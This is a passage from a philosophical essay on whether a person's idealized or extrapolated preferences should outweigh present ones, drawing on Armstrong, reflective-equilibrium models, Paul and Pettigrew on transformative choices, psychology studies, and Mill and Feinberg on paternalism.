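The same arithmetic applies to trust. If you are 90 percent confident that each of six versions will choose its successor well, and the choices are independent, you should be only about 53 percent confident that all six will choose well. But the choices may not be independent, because a later version might repair an earlier mistake, or the mistake might make that version less able to recognize it.

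Counting verdicts treats a change of mind about lemonade as equal to a change of mind about destroying all life. It also ignores whether the lost verdicts were errors. If 47 of Armstrong's verdicts were like Alfred's belief that his robot puppy had feelings, he should be glad to lose them. A medical student may give up half of her opinions about treating patients by the time she qualifies, as we hope she will. So the size of the total change doesn't tell us whether to reject it, and we need some way to tell whether it corrected mistakes or discarded sound opinions.

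### A veto for the first version

One of Armstrong's commenters suggested treating a change to your values like any other action with consequences. Before making it, you work out everything that would follow, including later changes to your values. If you find the result objectionable now, you don't take the first step. This would stop Armstrong 1 from becoming Armstrong 2, and Gandhi from taking even one pill unless he already had a fence.

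Armstrong would similarly let his initial values dominate when there is a large conflict. In a later post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he sets a looser standard. Any method of making a person's contradictory values consistent should avoid outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values. This standard permits a good deal of change that a strict veto would block.

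The commenter who proposed the veto also criticized it because a profoundly racist person would never accept a version of his values that wasn't racist, even if that version came from seeing more evidence and having fewer biases. The veto would protect his racism just as well as it protected Armstrong's concern for living things.

Another commenter imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the next demand would be rights for women. He correctly predicts where this would lead, but mistakenly thinks the result would be bad. The commenter concluded that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the final values until he has gone through all the arguments, because his own values may already imply things he would find absurd.

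We could correct the racist's facts before asking for his vote. That would help if his contempt depends on false beliefs about the people he despises, but not if he wants them to do badly for its own sake, as Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer. We could then take him through the arguments, but by the end he may already have become the later version of himself, and his vote would no longer be the original person's veto. Delaying the vote gives less protection to his ignorance, but also to whatever he was right about.

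The veto has a similar problem with children. A commenter imagined children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play as adults. They dislike this, call it "the problem of growing up", and look for a safe way to prevent it. Most adults would say the children shouldn't get their way.

The commenter admitted that the analogy was shallow and emotional, and the case is less clear than it first seems. Someone replied that adults worry about jobs and bills mostly because they have to, and that doing as little work as is needed to play as much as possible sounds better than either a child's values or a strict work ethic. If so, many adults have kept the child's terminal preferences and learned what they must do to satisfy them. Armstrong mentioned that he and his colleagues had discussed whether it would be right to create beings with adult intelligence and a child's preferences.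 If such beings are possible, a child could gain an adult's understanding without losing the love of play, and we would need a separate reason for taking that love away.

The racist is a stronger counterexample than the child because we can often say what he has got wrong. For the child, we mostly rely on the word of adults, who have already been through the change.

### Debates and step limits

Another test would have the first and last versions argue. If Armstrong 7 convinces Armstrong 1, the later values stand. If Armstrong 1 can be persuaded to agree with Armstrong 4 but no further, the extrapolation stops there. This gives the racist a chance to learn something, and it requires Armstrong 7 to explain his objection to deer.

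But someone can be convinced by hypnosis or clever manipulation. A commenter added that Armstrong 7 might not regard this as cheating. Perhaps his society accepts hypnosis as a way to talk to slower minds, and a long argument would waste resources that could save lives.

The debate's proposer then ruled out any method that the other party would consider manipulative if they had all the facts. But no one can give Armstrong 1 all the facts, and deciding which ones are morally relevant is a large part of the original problem. A commenter suggested that the two exchange only written statements of the form "if this, then that", each with a probability attached. That might prevent hypnosis, but the commenter wasn't sure how many racists would change their minds this way. The proposer was prepared to accept that some never would.

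The veto's proposer suggested limiting the number of steps to two or three as a compromise. Your values could then change somewhat without having time to become horrifying. You could later raise or lower the limit if the version of you extrapolated within the current limit approved.

This limit is like Gandhi's fence, except that the later self is allowed to move it. If Armstrong 3 can allow three more steps, and Armstrong 6 another three, the limit only slows the change. Making it permanent would solve that problem, but a step has no natural size. Five of Gandhi's pills could be five steps, or one step if he swallowed them together, and a single religious conversion might change a person more than a dozen small adjustments. A permanent three-step limit would also stop a racist who needed four steps to get over his racism.

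### Adjusting general and particular wishes together

One commenter thought the story went wrong by giving too much power to wishes about wishes. Armstrong 1's wish to be more altruistic changes his other preferences without ever being revised in light of them. The commenter preferred *reflective equilibrium*, a method named by Rawls. You start with judgments about particular cases and look for general principles that fit them. When the two conflict, you may revise either, and you continue until they agree.

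Under this method, Armstrong could keep his conviction that a deer matters more than a rock and use it to correct his general wish for more altruism. He might decide that he had only ever wanted more altruism towards those who could benefit from it. The commenter expected less change overall, because a conflict between a conviction and a general wish can be settled by revising either one.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses a computer model of the method and gives a small example. Someone begins with three verdicts:

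- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- Nobody may push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.

The principle that you must let five die if saving them requires killing one fits the first and third verdicts but contradicts the second. The model scores each combination of verdicts and principles, giving 55 percent of the weight to how well they fit, 35 percent to how systematic the principles are, and 10 percent to how close the verdicts are to the original ones. With these weights, the person adopts the principle and gives up the verdict about the bystander. Many people would think the person should have given up the principle instead.

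The last of the three weights helps limit drift because the model compares each new set of verdicts with the original set. If it compared them only with the previous set, a long series of small departures could go unnoticed. But increasing that weight would also keep a racist close to his original views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry describes a permissive view on which any opinion may enter the process at the start, which would include his.

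Reflective equilibrium can also be temporary. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on an online forum, notes that philosophers usually use the term for a state in which a person's present judgments agree, though new considerations may upset it. Others use it for the state someone would reach after considering every possible argument. Armstrong could be in equilibrium in the first sense at every stage and still drift from one stage to the next.

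### The order of arguments

The same forum comment says that nobody has shown that a person's moral judgments would ever settle. They might settle in different places depending on the order in which the person considers the arguments, or they might never settle because the person keeps reviewing old arguments and changing positions.

One of Armstrong's commenters explained how order could matter. Nobody can take in every fact, so somebody has to choose which to present and when. You might care more about other people after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after hearing a hundred about people treating each other badly. Armstrong later gave an example in which a single phrase is enough to change someone's view. A person who has never thought about liposuction turns against it after hearing a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by", but would have approved if the description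 had begun "efficient people can optimise by".

Such effects can be permanent. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *abstracted idealized dynamics*, a commenter imagined that Bob could be corrected in any of several ways, each leading him to a different conclusion that he would then keep no matter what anyone told him. If Bob's extrapolated preference is whatever he ends up with after correction, it is indeterminate.

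Some defenders of extrapolation reply that people who learn about order effects will correct for them. A well-informed person would know that these effects exist. Most of us dislike the idea that our values depend on which speaker went first, and we would keep reflecting until they didn't.

This works when the effect is easy to undo. Someone who learns how the word "lazy" influenced her can read the other description and think again. It works less well when the arguments have changed the standards she uses to judge them. Suppose one order makes Bob an egoist and another makes him an altruist, and each Bob knows about the other. Both have a reason for doubt, but neither has been told which of them the order misled. The egoist may decide that he was lucky to hear the better argument first. Bob also learns about order effects at a particular point in the order, so his response may depend on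 what he has already heard.

Armstrong suggests averaging instead. You consider many futures in which a person forms an opinion on liposuction without undue manipulation, and give her wish to avoid it its average strength across those futures. He says that a good deal depends on which futures count, and that this still needs to be worked out. Averaging may also produce a preference she wouldn't have in any of the futures. If she would be strongly opposed in half of them and indifferent in the other half, the average is mild opposition.

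### What convergence would and would not show

A process converges for one person if it leads them to the same verdicts by different routes and those verdicts then stay stable. To test this, we would have to put the same person through the process many times from the same starting point, vary the order of the arguments and the person's mood when hearing them, and see whether the final verdicts matched. Then we would have to present new arguments, repeat the old ones, and check that nothing important changed. To claim that the process converges for people in general, we would also have to vary the starting values.

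Changes that keep getting smaller can still add up to a large one. Suppose the first change replaces ten of Armstrong's 100 original verdicts. If each later change replaces half as many as the one before, on average, the total never exceeds twenty. But if the second replaces a half of ten, the third a third of ten, the fourth a quarter of ten, and so on, the total passes twenty at the fourth change and thirty at the eleventh. It would eventually include every verdict he began with, even though the latest change alone would suggest that his views had nearly settled.

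Repeated revision can fail to settle in other ways. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* imagined using a procedure for extrapolating wishes to work out how to improve that same procedure, then repeating this with each improved version. The answers might converge, swing back and forth, or move towards something nobody would consider reasonable. Where they settle might also depend on the first procedure. Sanity checks would help, but they might only reflect our own biases, and a result could pass them all and still be mad in a way we hadn't anticipated.

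Freivogel's simulations give some idea of how often a very simple process converges. The agents had verdicts on up to seven sentences linked by randomly generated arguments. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, where the combined score was as high as possible and the principles fitted the verdicts exactly. Of these, 10,440 had only one such endpoint. In the other 3,181, the same starting point led to two or more, depending on how the program broke ties. Freivogel also compared 2,444 pairs of agents who had different starting verdicts but the same arguments, and who each had a single endpoint. Only 648 of these pairs reached the same endpoint.

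The process still left far fewer positions than it started with. When Freivogel tried every possible starting point for 30 sets of arguments, the median set had 870 starting points that reached a full equilibrium and only 22 different endpoints. But in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which every agent was sure to reach equilibrium, and found it surprisingly hard to get a community to settle on a few equilibria. Real people have far more than seven opinions and, unlike Freivogel's agents, argue with one another.

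Armstrong worries about having too few endpoints. He says a process that took ten trillion starting points to a thousand endpoints would clearly be flawed, because it would determine the outcome more than the initial values did. A commenter disagreed, since many problems have far more starting points than good solutions. We can't tell from the number of endpoints alone which explanation is right. Freivogel's sentences had no content, so there was no moral truth for the agents to discover, yet hundreds of starting points led to a couple of dozen endpoints. Freivogel thinks the preference for systematic principles explains much of the agreement.

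Someone's answer can also be stable because they have stopped listening. The commenter who imagined Bob worried that if Bob's final view defines his true values, Bob can't be stubbornly wrong. Once no argument can change his mind, even his contradictions would count as part of what he truly values.

Convergence would be better evidence if we could explain it. Suppose racists and non-racists heard the arguments in many different orders, and nearly all ended up rejecting racism. If the racists changed their minds because they learned that particular beliefs were false, we could check those beliefs. If they changed only because the procedure rewarded simple principles, or kept them listening until they gave in, we would learn about the procedure from their agreement rather than about racism. Armstrong 1 could likewise ask why a process turned everybody into Armstrong 7.

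## Whether people judge better after they change

Nobody can run Armstrong through the arguments in every possible order, but looking at how people change in ordinary life is a rough substitute. Some people who emigrate, convert, marry or have children come to want what they used to dislike. Railton's argument from hindsight relied on changes like these. It worked well for Lonnie because he felt better after drinking clear fluids, regardless of his new opinion of milk. When a change goes deeper, the main evidence that it was an improvement is often the changed person's own testimony.

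### Asking the vampires

*Becoming a Vampire* (L. A. Paul, 2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and permanent. Your friends, who used to share your interests and outlook, have all accepted, and they urge you to join them. They say they would never go back, that life now has a purpose it lacked before, and that they can't explain it to a mere human. Paul deals with the moral objection by having modern vampires drink the blood of cows and chickens.

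Becoming a vampire would teach you what being a vampire is like, which you can't learn any other way, and it would change what you care about. The first kind of change is called *epistemically transformative* and the second *personally transformative*. Tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit, changes people only in the first way. Some people love it and others find it disgusting, and someone who has never tried it can't say whether she would like it more than pineapple. But if she orders it and hates it, she has only had a bad breakfast. Paul thinks that having a first child changes people in both ways, and that a cochlear implant can do the same for someone who has always been deaf.

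Paul argues that your friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter, because they report the preferences of vampires. How much their enthusiasm should count depends on how likely they would be to feel it if the bite had only changed their tastes. Suppose you think it equally likely that the bite improves people's lives and that it only gives them a vampire's tastes. If 95 in 100 people would be delighted in the first case and 90 in 100 in the second, learning that one friend is delighted should raise your confidence that the bite is an improvement from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If only 40 in 100 would be delighted in the second case, it should raise your confidence to about 70 percent.

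Before relying on later approval, we need to know how often people would approve of a change that did them no good. We need to know the same about an idealized self that approves of its own idealization. Sobel's example of the first kisses showed that such a self can't simply claim to have tried everything.

Some philosophers think we know more beforehand than Paul allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what being a parent is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems rational to look even though you don't know what you will see. Paul replies that you would then be choosing without considering what the experience would be like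 for you, and most people do consider that when they think about having children.

The box deals well with ignorance, but it doesn't help with changed standards. If looking inside also altered what people counted as a good experience, their reports would be as hard to use as the vampires'. Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. That lets one present preference, curiosity, decide, and it offers little to someone who isn't curious about being a vampire.

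### Being glad afterwards

Later approval can be sincere, well informed and still irrelevant. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Deborah, who has decided to have a baby and is choosing when to conceive. She has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and won't wish she had had a different one, so she can correctly predict that she will be glad she didn't wait.

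Nearly everyone thinks Deborah should wait three months to conceive. Pettigrew argues that she would be just as attached to a child conceived then, so her later gladness doesn't favor either choice. But she now strongly prefers to have a child without the illness, which favors waiting. The later Deborah hasn't been brainwashed and may know far more about her child, but she is answering a different question, which is whether she would give up this child for another. Pettigrew mentions a similar worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein have about nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. Someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

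Pettigrew thinks we should compare how much you would like the result of each choice once you have it, which your later ranking of the results may not reflect. For example, a cafeteria might offer you pill A followed by lemon sorbet, or pill B followed by dark chocolate ice cream. Pill A makes you love sorbet and love ice cream even more. Pill B makes you hate both, but ice cream slightly less. Whichever you choose, you will then prefer ice cream to sorbet, so after pill A you will wish you had the other dessert. Pill A is still obviously the better choice, since you will love what you get.

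Krister Bykvist had reached a similar conclusion about marriage. In Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, and again in Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the example is a person who will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she stays single. Marriage would give her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage couldn't live up to. The later article represents such cases with numbers, where a positive number means that she favors a life and a negative one that she disfavors it:

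| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---:|---:|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

If a woman would prefer being single once she married, but would prefer being married if she stayed single, neither preference can settle whether she should marry. Bykvist compares the rating she would give marriage while married, −2, with the rating she would give single life while single, 6, and therefore recommends staying single. He doesn't count the 8 she would give marriage while single, because she would be rating a marriage she never had.

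Idealization may bring the two selves into agreement in some cases but not in others. If the single self knew that she would dislike being married, she might see no point in it. Bykvist accepts this for people who want to be married only on condition that they will go on wanting it. But a woman who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she will enjoy it, just as you can want to be honest next year even if by then you have become a contented liar. Full information gives her no reason to drop the wish.

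Bykvist then considers a stranger case, in which both selves agree. Suppose that a woman in one career would rate it 0 and a second career −2, while in the second career she would rate the first 8 and the second 6. She prefers the first career whichever she is in, but she would be indifferent to the first while pursuing it and would like the second while pursuing that. Bykvist concludes that the second is better for her. If he is right, even well-informed selves who all agree can be wrong about what is good for a person, because their rankings leave out how much each of them likes her own life.

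People sometimes have good reason to think they judge better after they change. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. The novel would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. After writing it, she would probably know more about novels and might be right about this one's faults. It wouldn't follow that she should never have written it, especially since she would have learned to see those faults by writing it.

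In other cases, it seems unlikely that the later preference corrects anything. Pettigrew discusses a deathbed example that Richard Brandt attributed to Derek Parfit and James Griffin. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always wanted to face death without religious comfort. In his last minutes he is terrified and wants a priest. He won't live to regret the decision, so if a person's latest preference were always the best guide to his good, the priest should come. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. One could also think that Bill's values have changed and that he is entitled to change them, but few people would say that terror has improved his judgment.

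### When the present self seems to be wrong

A person's present wishes should not always prevail. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) describes Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent major depression. Sharon is rather proud of her illness, which she has come to see as something she must bear to have her talent. A medication would end the depressions, but it would also change her personality, and she would give up painting. She would find other work that she enjoyed just as much, keep relationships that her illness now makes impossible, and look back on the medication as an excellent choice, though at present she wants none of this.

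Hawkins expects most readers to agree that the change would be good for Sharon, and they probably will. Sharon's later approval can't be the whole reason, since Deborah would approve of her choice too. Sharon would also stop having episodes in which she can do hardly anything, and she would be able to stay close to people. Her case resembles Lonnie's more than the vampires' because we can point to something that would go better, apart from her opinion of the change.

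Hawkins is drawn to the view that the best choice for Sharon depends on the good and bad things in her possible futures, not on what she wants now or would want with full information. Hawkins acknowledges that this view, unless qualified, would justify too many radical changes. It would presumably imply that Arneson should take his pill, since he would be happier reading about science than he is with Sam and his mountain bike. Hawkins doesn't think it solves the problem just to say that a sufficiently changed person is somebody else. Most people would think that Sharon should take the medication but that Arneson may refuse his pill, and a good theory has to explain the difference without just deferring to whichever self we agree with.

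### Dividing the decision between selves

Pettigrew wrote his book after struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change his values to suit a parent's life, and he wanted to know which values he should use to decide. He proposes treating a person as something like a company, with the present self as a chief executive who makes decisions on behalf of all the person's selves, past, present and future.

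We often defer to our later selves about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, after seeing a better forecast, you will be 70 percent confident of rain on Saturday, you should normally be 70 percent confident now. Your present and later selves both want to be right about Saturday, so neither has reason to object to using the best available estimate. Pettigrew thinks values are different. A police recruit who comes to care more about conformity and less about independence needn't be any closer to the truth than she was. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively worse than others, as the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but he doubts that there is an exact fact about how much better it is to study particle physics than to play in a band.

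Anyone who treats an extrapolated preference as evidence of an independent good will want to resist this. They can say that holding a baby for the first time teaches some people how much family matters. But they then need a way to tell whether a change of values comes from learning something, as when someone sees a better forecast, or is like the change caused by the vampire's bite.

Pettigrew's rule gives each self a weight and takes the average. Suppose a woman now rates parenthood 2 out of 10 and childlessness 8. If she had a child, she would come to rate parenthood 9. If she didn't, she would later rate childlessness 7. Let *w* be the weight on her present self, so that the later self who would actually exist gets 1 − *w*. The two options then score as follows:

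- Parenthood: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*
- Childlessness: 8*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 + *w*

The scores are equal when 9 − 7*w* = 7 + *w*, which gives *w* = 0.25. She should have a child if *w* is lower than that, but not if it's higher.

| Weight on the present self | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 8.30 | 7.10 |
| 0.25 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 7.50 |

The calculation ignores the later parent's opinion of childlessness, which might be very low. That opinion reflects the same gladness that misled us in Deborah's case. If we gave the woman's present self no weight, parenthood would win by 9 to 7, the same comparison Bykvist makes. With equal weights, childlessness wins by a wide margin because she dislikes the idea of parenthood so much now.

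The threshold depends on her forecast. If there is a 30 percent chance that she would rate parenthood only 4 after having a child, the expected later rating falls from 9 to 7.5, and parenthood wins only if the weight on her present self is below about 0.08. The answer also depends on whether the two selves use the same scale. If people who become parents simply start giving higher ratings, so that the later parent's 9 equals only a 7 on the present scale, childlessness wins whenever the present self has any weight.

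Pettigrew spends a chapter on how to compare the scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul is still unconvinced, and that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests such comparisons are hard. Paul also objects that the rule treats your future selves as if they were other people. A company can balance its members' interests without becoming any of them, but the woman who has the child will have to live as its mother.

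### What could fix the weights

If the theory tells the woman to have a child at a weight of 0.24 but not at 0.26, she needs to know which weight is right. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory places almost no rational constraint on the weights beyond requiring them to add up to one. She could decide by other means and then choose weights that fit her decision.

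The obvious remedy is to give every self the same weight at all times, which would also prevent a kind of inconsistency. If you always favor your current self, your choices can reverse over time, and you may pay for something and then pay again to exchange it. Pettigrew doesn't think such reversals make you irrational. If you prefer one musical in the morning and another in the afternoon, you may waste money on tickets, but no fixed preference would serve both selves better in every situation. He also thinks that equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions. You may share few memories or values with the person you will be in fifty years, so a rule that gave that person's wishes as much weight as your own could seem to have little to do with you.

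Pettigrew replies that some weights are more reasonable than others, even if reason doesn't require any particular set. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to your present self through shared memories, beliefs and values. He adds that you may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for you. Blandine, for example, spent years practicing instruments and studying so that she could be a musician and still support herself. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics at a university that admitted her because of that work. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her past self's wishes, and may even be obliged to, whereas someone who assumed that every change of values was a correction would give them none.

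In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his book, Pettigrew says that your duties to your other selves require you to give them some weight but leave "a lot of wiggle room". That may be precise enough for many decisions. A woman deciding whether to have a child wouldn't need a more exact figure if parenthood was the better choice at every weight between 0.1 and 0.6.

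But connectedness favors staying as you are, because Pettigrew lets the weights vary with the outcome. Suppose our prospective parent gives her present self a weight of 0.2 if she stays childless and 0.3 if she becomes a parent, since the parent would be less like her. Parenthood then scores 6.9 and childlessness 7.2. With a weight of 0.2 in both cases, parenthood would have won with 7.6. By the same reasoning, an idealized self would get less weight the more idealization had changed her values. This limits galaxy Joe's influence over Joe, but it also gives very little influence to a later self who has changed a great deal for the better.

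Burri compares two pension savers. Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities, but he knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew says Fernando should commit the money now, partly because he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self. Fernanda wants the portraits now and would later prefer to give to charity. Connectedness implies that she should commit the money to the portraits, but Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable to favor the later, more generous Fernanda.

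Pettigrew could accept this. He doesn't claim that his list of considerations is complete, so we could add that morally better values deserve more weight. We would then have to decide which self had the better values before setting the weights. This is easy for Fernanda but not for the prospective parent, who had hoped the method would help her compare the two selves. Burri recommends the book anyway and doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more guidance.

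### How well people foresee their own changes

Pettigrew's rule needs a forecast of what the later self will care about, and people seem to make these forecasts badly. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values or preferences had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected them to change in the next ten, or both. They then compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, for example 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' memories.

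Young, middle-aged and older people all believed they had changed a good deal but would change relatively little from now on. The difference between reported and predicted change was small in the personality data. The standardized coefficient for predicting change instead of reporting it was −0.14, which corresponds to roughly 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. The difference looked larger in answers about money. People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now.

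The method has weaknesses. Most of the participants came from the website of a French television show and the rest from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, according to Quoidbach and colleagues' data record. They may think about personal change more or less than other people do. Comparing 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds also means comparing different people, who grew up at slightly different times.

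Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, raises the more basic objection that the study relies on people's memories of their former selves. People may predict the future well enough but exaggerate how much they have changed, since most of us like to think we have made a lot of progress. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to address this by comparing their personality results with an American survey that had measured the same adults twice, about ten years apart. They concluded that mistaken predictions explained at least part of the effect. That comparison covered only personality, so memory could still explain more of the results for values and tastes.

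If the effect is real, it weakens one common reason for rejecting an extrapolated preference. Someone who says "I would never want that, however much I learned" is predicting her own future values, and people probably overestimate how long their present values will last. She should be less sure that a report of what her idealized self would want is wrong just because those wishes seem foreign to her. But the study gives her no reason to adopt them. It measured how much people changed or expected to change, not whether they changed for the better, and the participants had only got older, without going through anything like an idealization procedure.

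### What better information does to choices

Medicine provides a better test of the simplest improvement, giving people more facts. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options for treatment or screening, with their benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, has collected the randomized trials of these aids. Its 2024 update, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covered 209 trials involving 71 different decisions and 107,698 participants in total.

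Compared with usual care, the decision aids raised patients' scores on knowledge tests by about 12 points out of 100. Patients who used them were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. In the trials that measured it, they were also about 75 percent more likely to make an informed choice that matched their own stated values. Regret afterwards hardly differed between the groups.

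The aids had smaller effects on what people chose. In the previous edition of the review (2017), patients who used an aid were 14 percent less likely to choose major elective surgery and 12 percent less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. The estimate for surgery was barely distinguishable from no effect. If 50 in 100 patients would choose surgery under usual care, a 14 percent reduction means 43 would choose it with the aid.

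More than seven of those patients may have changed their minds. The trials compared groups, so the total would also fall by seven if fifteen patients turned against surgery and eight turned toward it. Still, the results suggest that ordinary information often changes a group's choices little, even when its members learn a good deal. In those cases, a helper who says that a patient would want something completely different "if only she knew the facts" should be able to say which fact would change her mind.

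The aids are a limited model of idealization. Many ask patients to rank what they care about as well as giving them information, so the trials can't isolate the effect of information. The aids also give far less than full information. A leaflet about surgery doesn't let a patient live through the recovery, so a fully informed patient might choose differently from both groups.

The reviewers measured success by whether a choice matched the patient's own values, which they took as given. Helping people choose by the values they already have is the kind of correction that helped Fred find his diamond. The trials support trusting better-informed people about means, at least when someone can check the facts. They provide no evidence about whether Sharon should give up painting or what Harriet should want.

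### Finding goodness underneath

When people imagine somebody's deeper or better self, they may be describing their own values. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) tested this in three studies of the "true self", the person someone supposedly is deep down. In the first, participants read about people who behaved morally or immorally and judged how far the behavior came from the true self. They were more likely to attribute the good behavior to it. They tended to think that a bad man who reformed had discovered who he really was, and that a good man who started behaving badly had lost touch with himself.

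The second study used behavior that liberals and conservatives disagree about. Each side was more inclined to see the true self in the behavior it approved of. The third tested whether people identify the true self with feelings or with considered beliefs. Neither idea explained the results, because participants identified the true self with whichever of the two led to conduct they thought was good.

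In 2018 Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported the same tendency among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of human beings in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related studies in which people treated moral character as one of the most central parts of who someone is. Participants also thought a person had changed more drastically when the change was for the worse or when the person didn't want it.

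Participants in these experiments judged brief descriptions of strangers, and the word "true" may have encouraged them to say something admiring. They weren't designing an idealization procedure, and no study can compare their guesses with a finished idealized self. The results also don't prove that people lack a good true self, since everyone may be kind underneath and the participants may have recognized this.

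They do give us a reason to distrust anyone's claim about what somebody else would want after reflection, particularly when it agrees with the speaker's own morality. A liberal and a conservative could each sincerely try to work out what the same confused young man would want if he thought clearly, and each conclude that he would want what their own politics favors. More facts about him might not help, because they would still disagree about which of his wishes were really his.

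The bias can also affect how you picture your own idealized self. If you admire generosity, you will probably imagine that self as generous, and then find it easy to trust. Our confidence that an idealized Harriet would lose her malice may likewise come mostly from our dislike of malice. We could test that confidence by asking what Harriet would learn that would make her stop wanting her co-worker to suffer.

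## Whether others may act on what you would want instead of what you want

Suppose someone passes that test. They know what you would want after a sensible idealization procedure and can correctly say what would change your mind, but you still want something else. They may need more than this before they act against your present preference. Harriet is a poor example here, because we may stop her from hurting her co-worker for the co-worker's sake, whatever her idealized self wants. The question is harder when only the person whose wishes we override stands to lose.

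### The man on the unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill discusses an easy case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks an official or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. He sees no real infringement of the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

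The man's idealized self hardly matters here. Like Fred, who asked for the wrong box, he is doing something that won't get him what he already wants. He wants to stay alive more than he wants to use this bridge, and a warning would have turned him back just as well.

Mill keeps the exception narrow. If the bridge is only risky, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back. This does not apply to children, the delirious, or people too excited or absorbed to think. Similarly, he thinks the law may require a warning label on poison, because no buyer can wish not to know that it is poisonous. But always requiring a doctor's certificate would sometimes prevent people from getting poison for legitimate uses.

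Now suppose the bridge is sound, and the man is crossing it to enter a monastery because he wants a life of prayer for its own sake. He is right about all the facts that bear on his choice, but after years of reflection he would lose interest in prayer and want to build boats. If we seize him, we frustrate his strongest wish without satisfying any other wish he has now. He might thank us in the end, but that wouldn't be enough to justify seizing him, since Deborah would be glad of her choice too.

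Instead of holding him back, we could give him a drug that made him want to build boats. But Franklin and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, and that a good result doesn't always justify the method. The man might be willing to be argued out of the monastery but still object to being secretly drugged.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. *Soft paternalism* lets others stop a person from harming himself when his conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* lets them protect him even from harmful choices he makes voluntarily. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind. Ignorance, threats, drugs and severe mental illness can all make a choice nonvoluntary in his sense.

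In an earlier article, Feinberg imagined a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor considers harmful. If the patient insists that the drug is safe, they disagree about a fact, and a soft paternalist can side with the doctor. If the patient accepts that it will harm him but thinks the pleasure is worth it, he has made a judgment about his own life, and only a hard paternalist would stop him for his own good.

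The same distinction sorts the bridge cases:

| What happens | Kind of paternalism |
|---|---|
| We stop a man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe | Soft |
| We hold him briefly to find out whether he knows | Soft |
| We stop a man who knows the risk and accepts it | Hard |
| We stop a man from entering a monastery that his idealized self would avoid | Hard |

Feinberg's allowance for a brief delay matters because we often can't tell whether the person we have stopped knows the bridge is unsafe. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people who approach the bridge have missed the warning sign, and the other two have read it and are trying to reach an injured child. Holding each person for ten seconds to ask if they have seen the sign saves the 98 and barely hinders the other two. Holding everyone until somebody repairs the bridge would protect the 98 no better and would completely override the other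 two people's choice to cross.

A hard paternalist could claim to be a soft one by arguing that nobody who really understood life would enter a monastery, so the choice to enter one isn't voluntary. By that standard we are all ignorant, since nobody has full information. Soft paternalism remains distinct from hard paternalism only if "voluntary" describes how the person is choosing now, not whether he would make the same choice after becoming much wiser and better informed.

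Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor a false belief makes a person's decision less autonomous. If that is right, the man who steps toward the bridge is making an autonomous decision. We could still defend the rescue by pointing to his wish to stay alive, but we would have to admit that we had interfered with his autonomous decision.

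### Berlin and the "real" self

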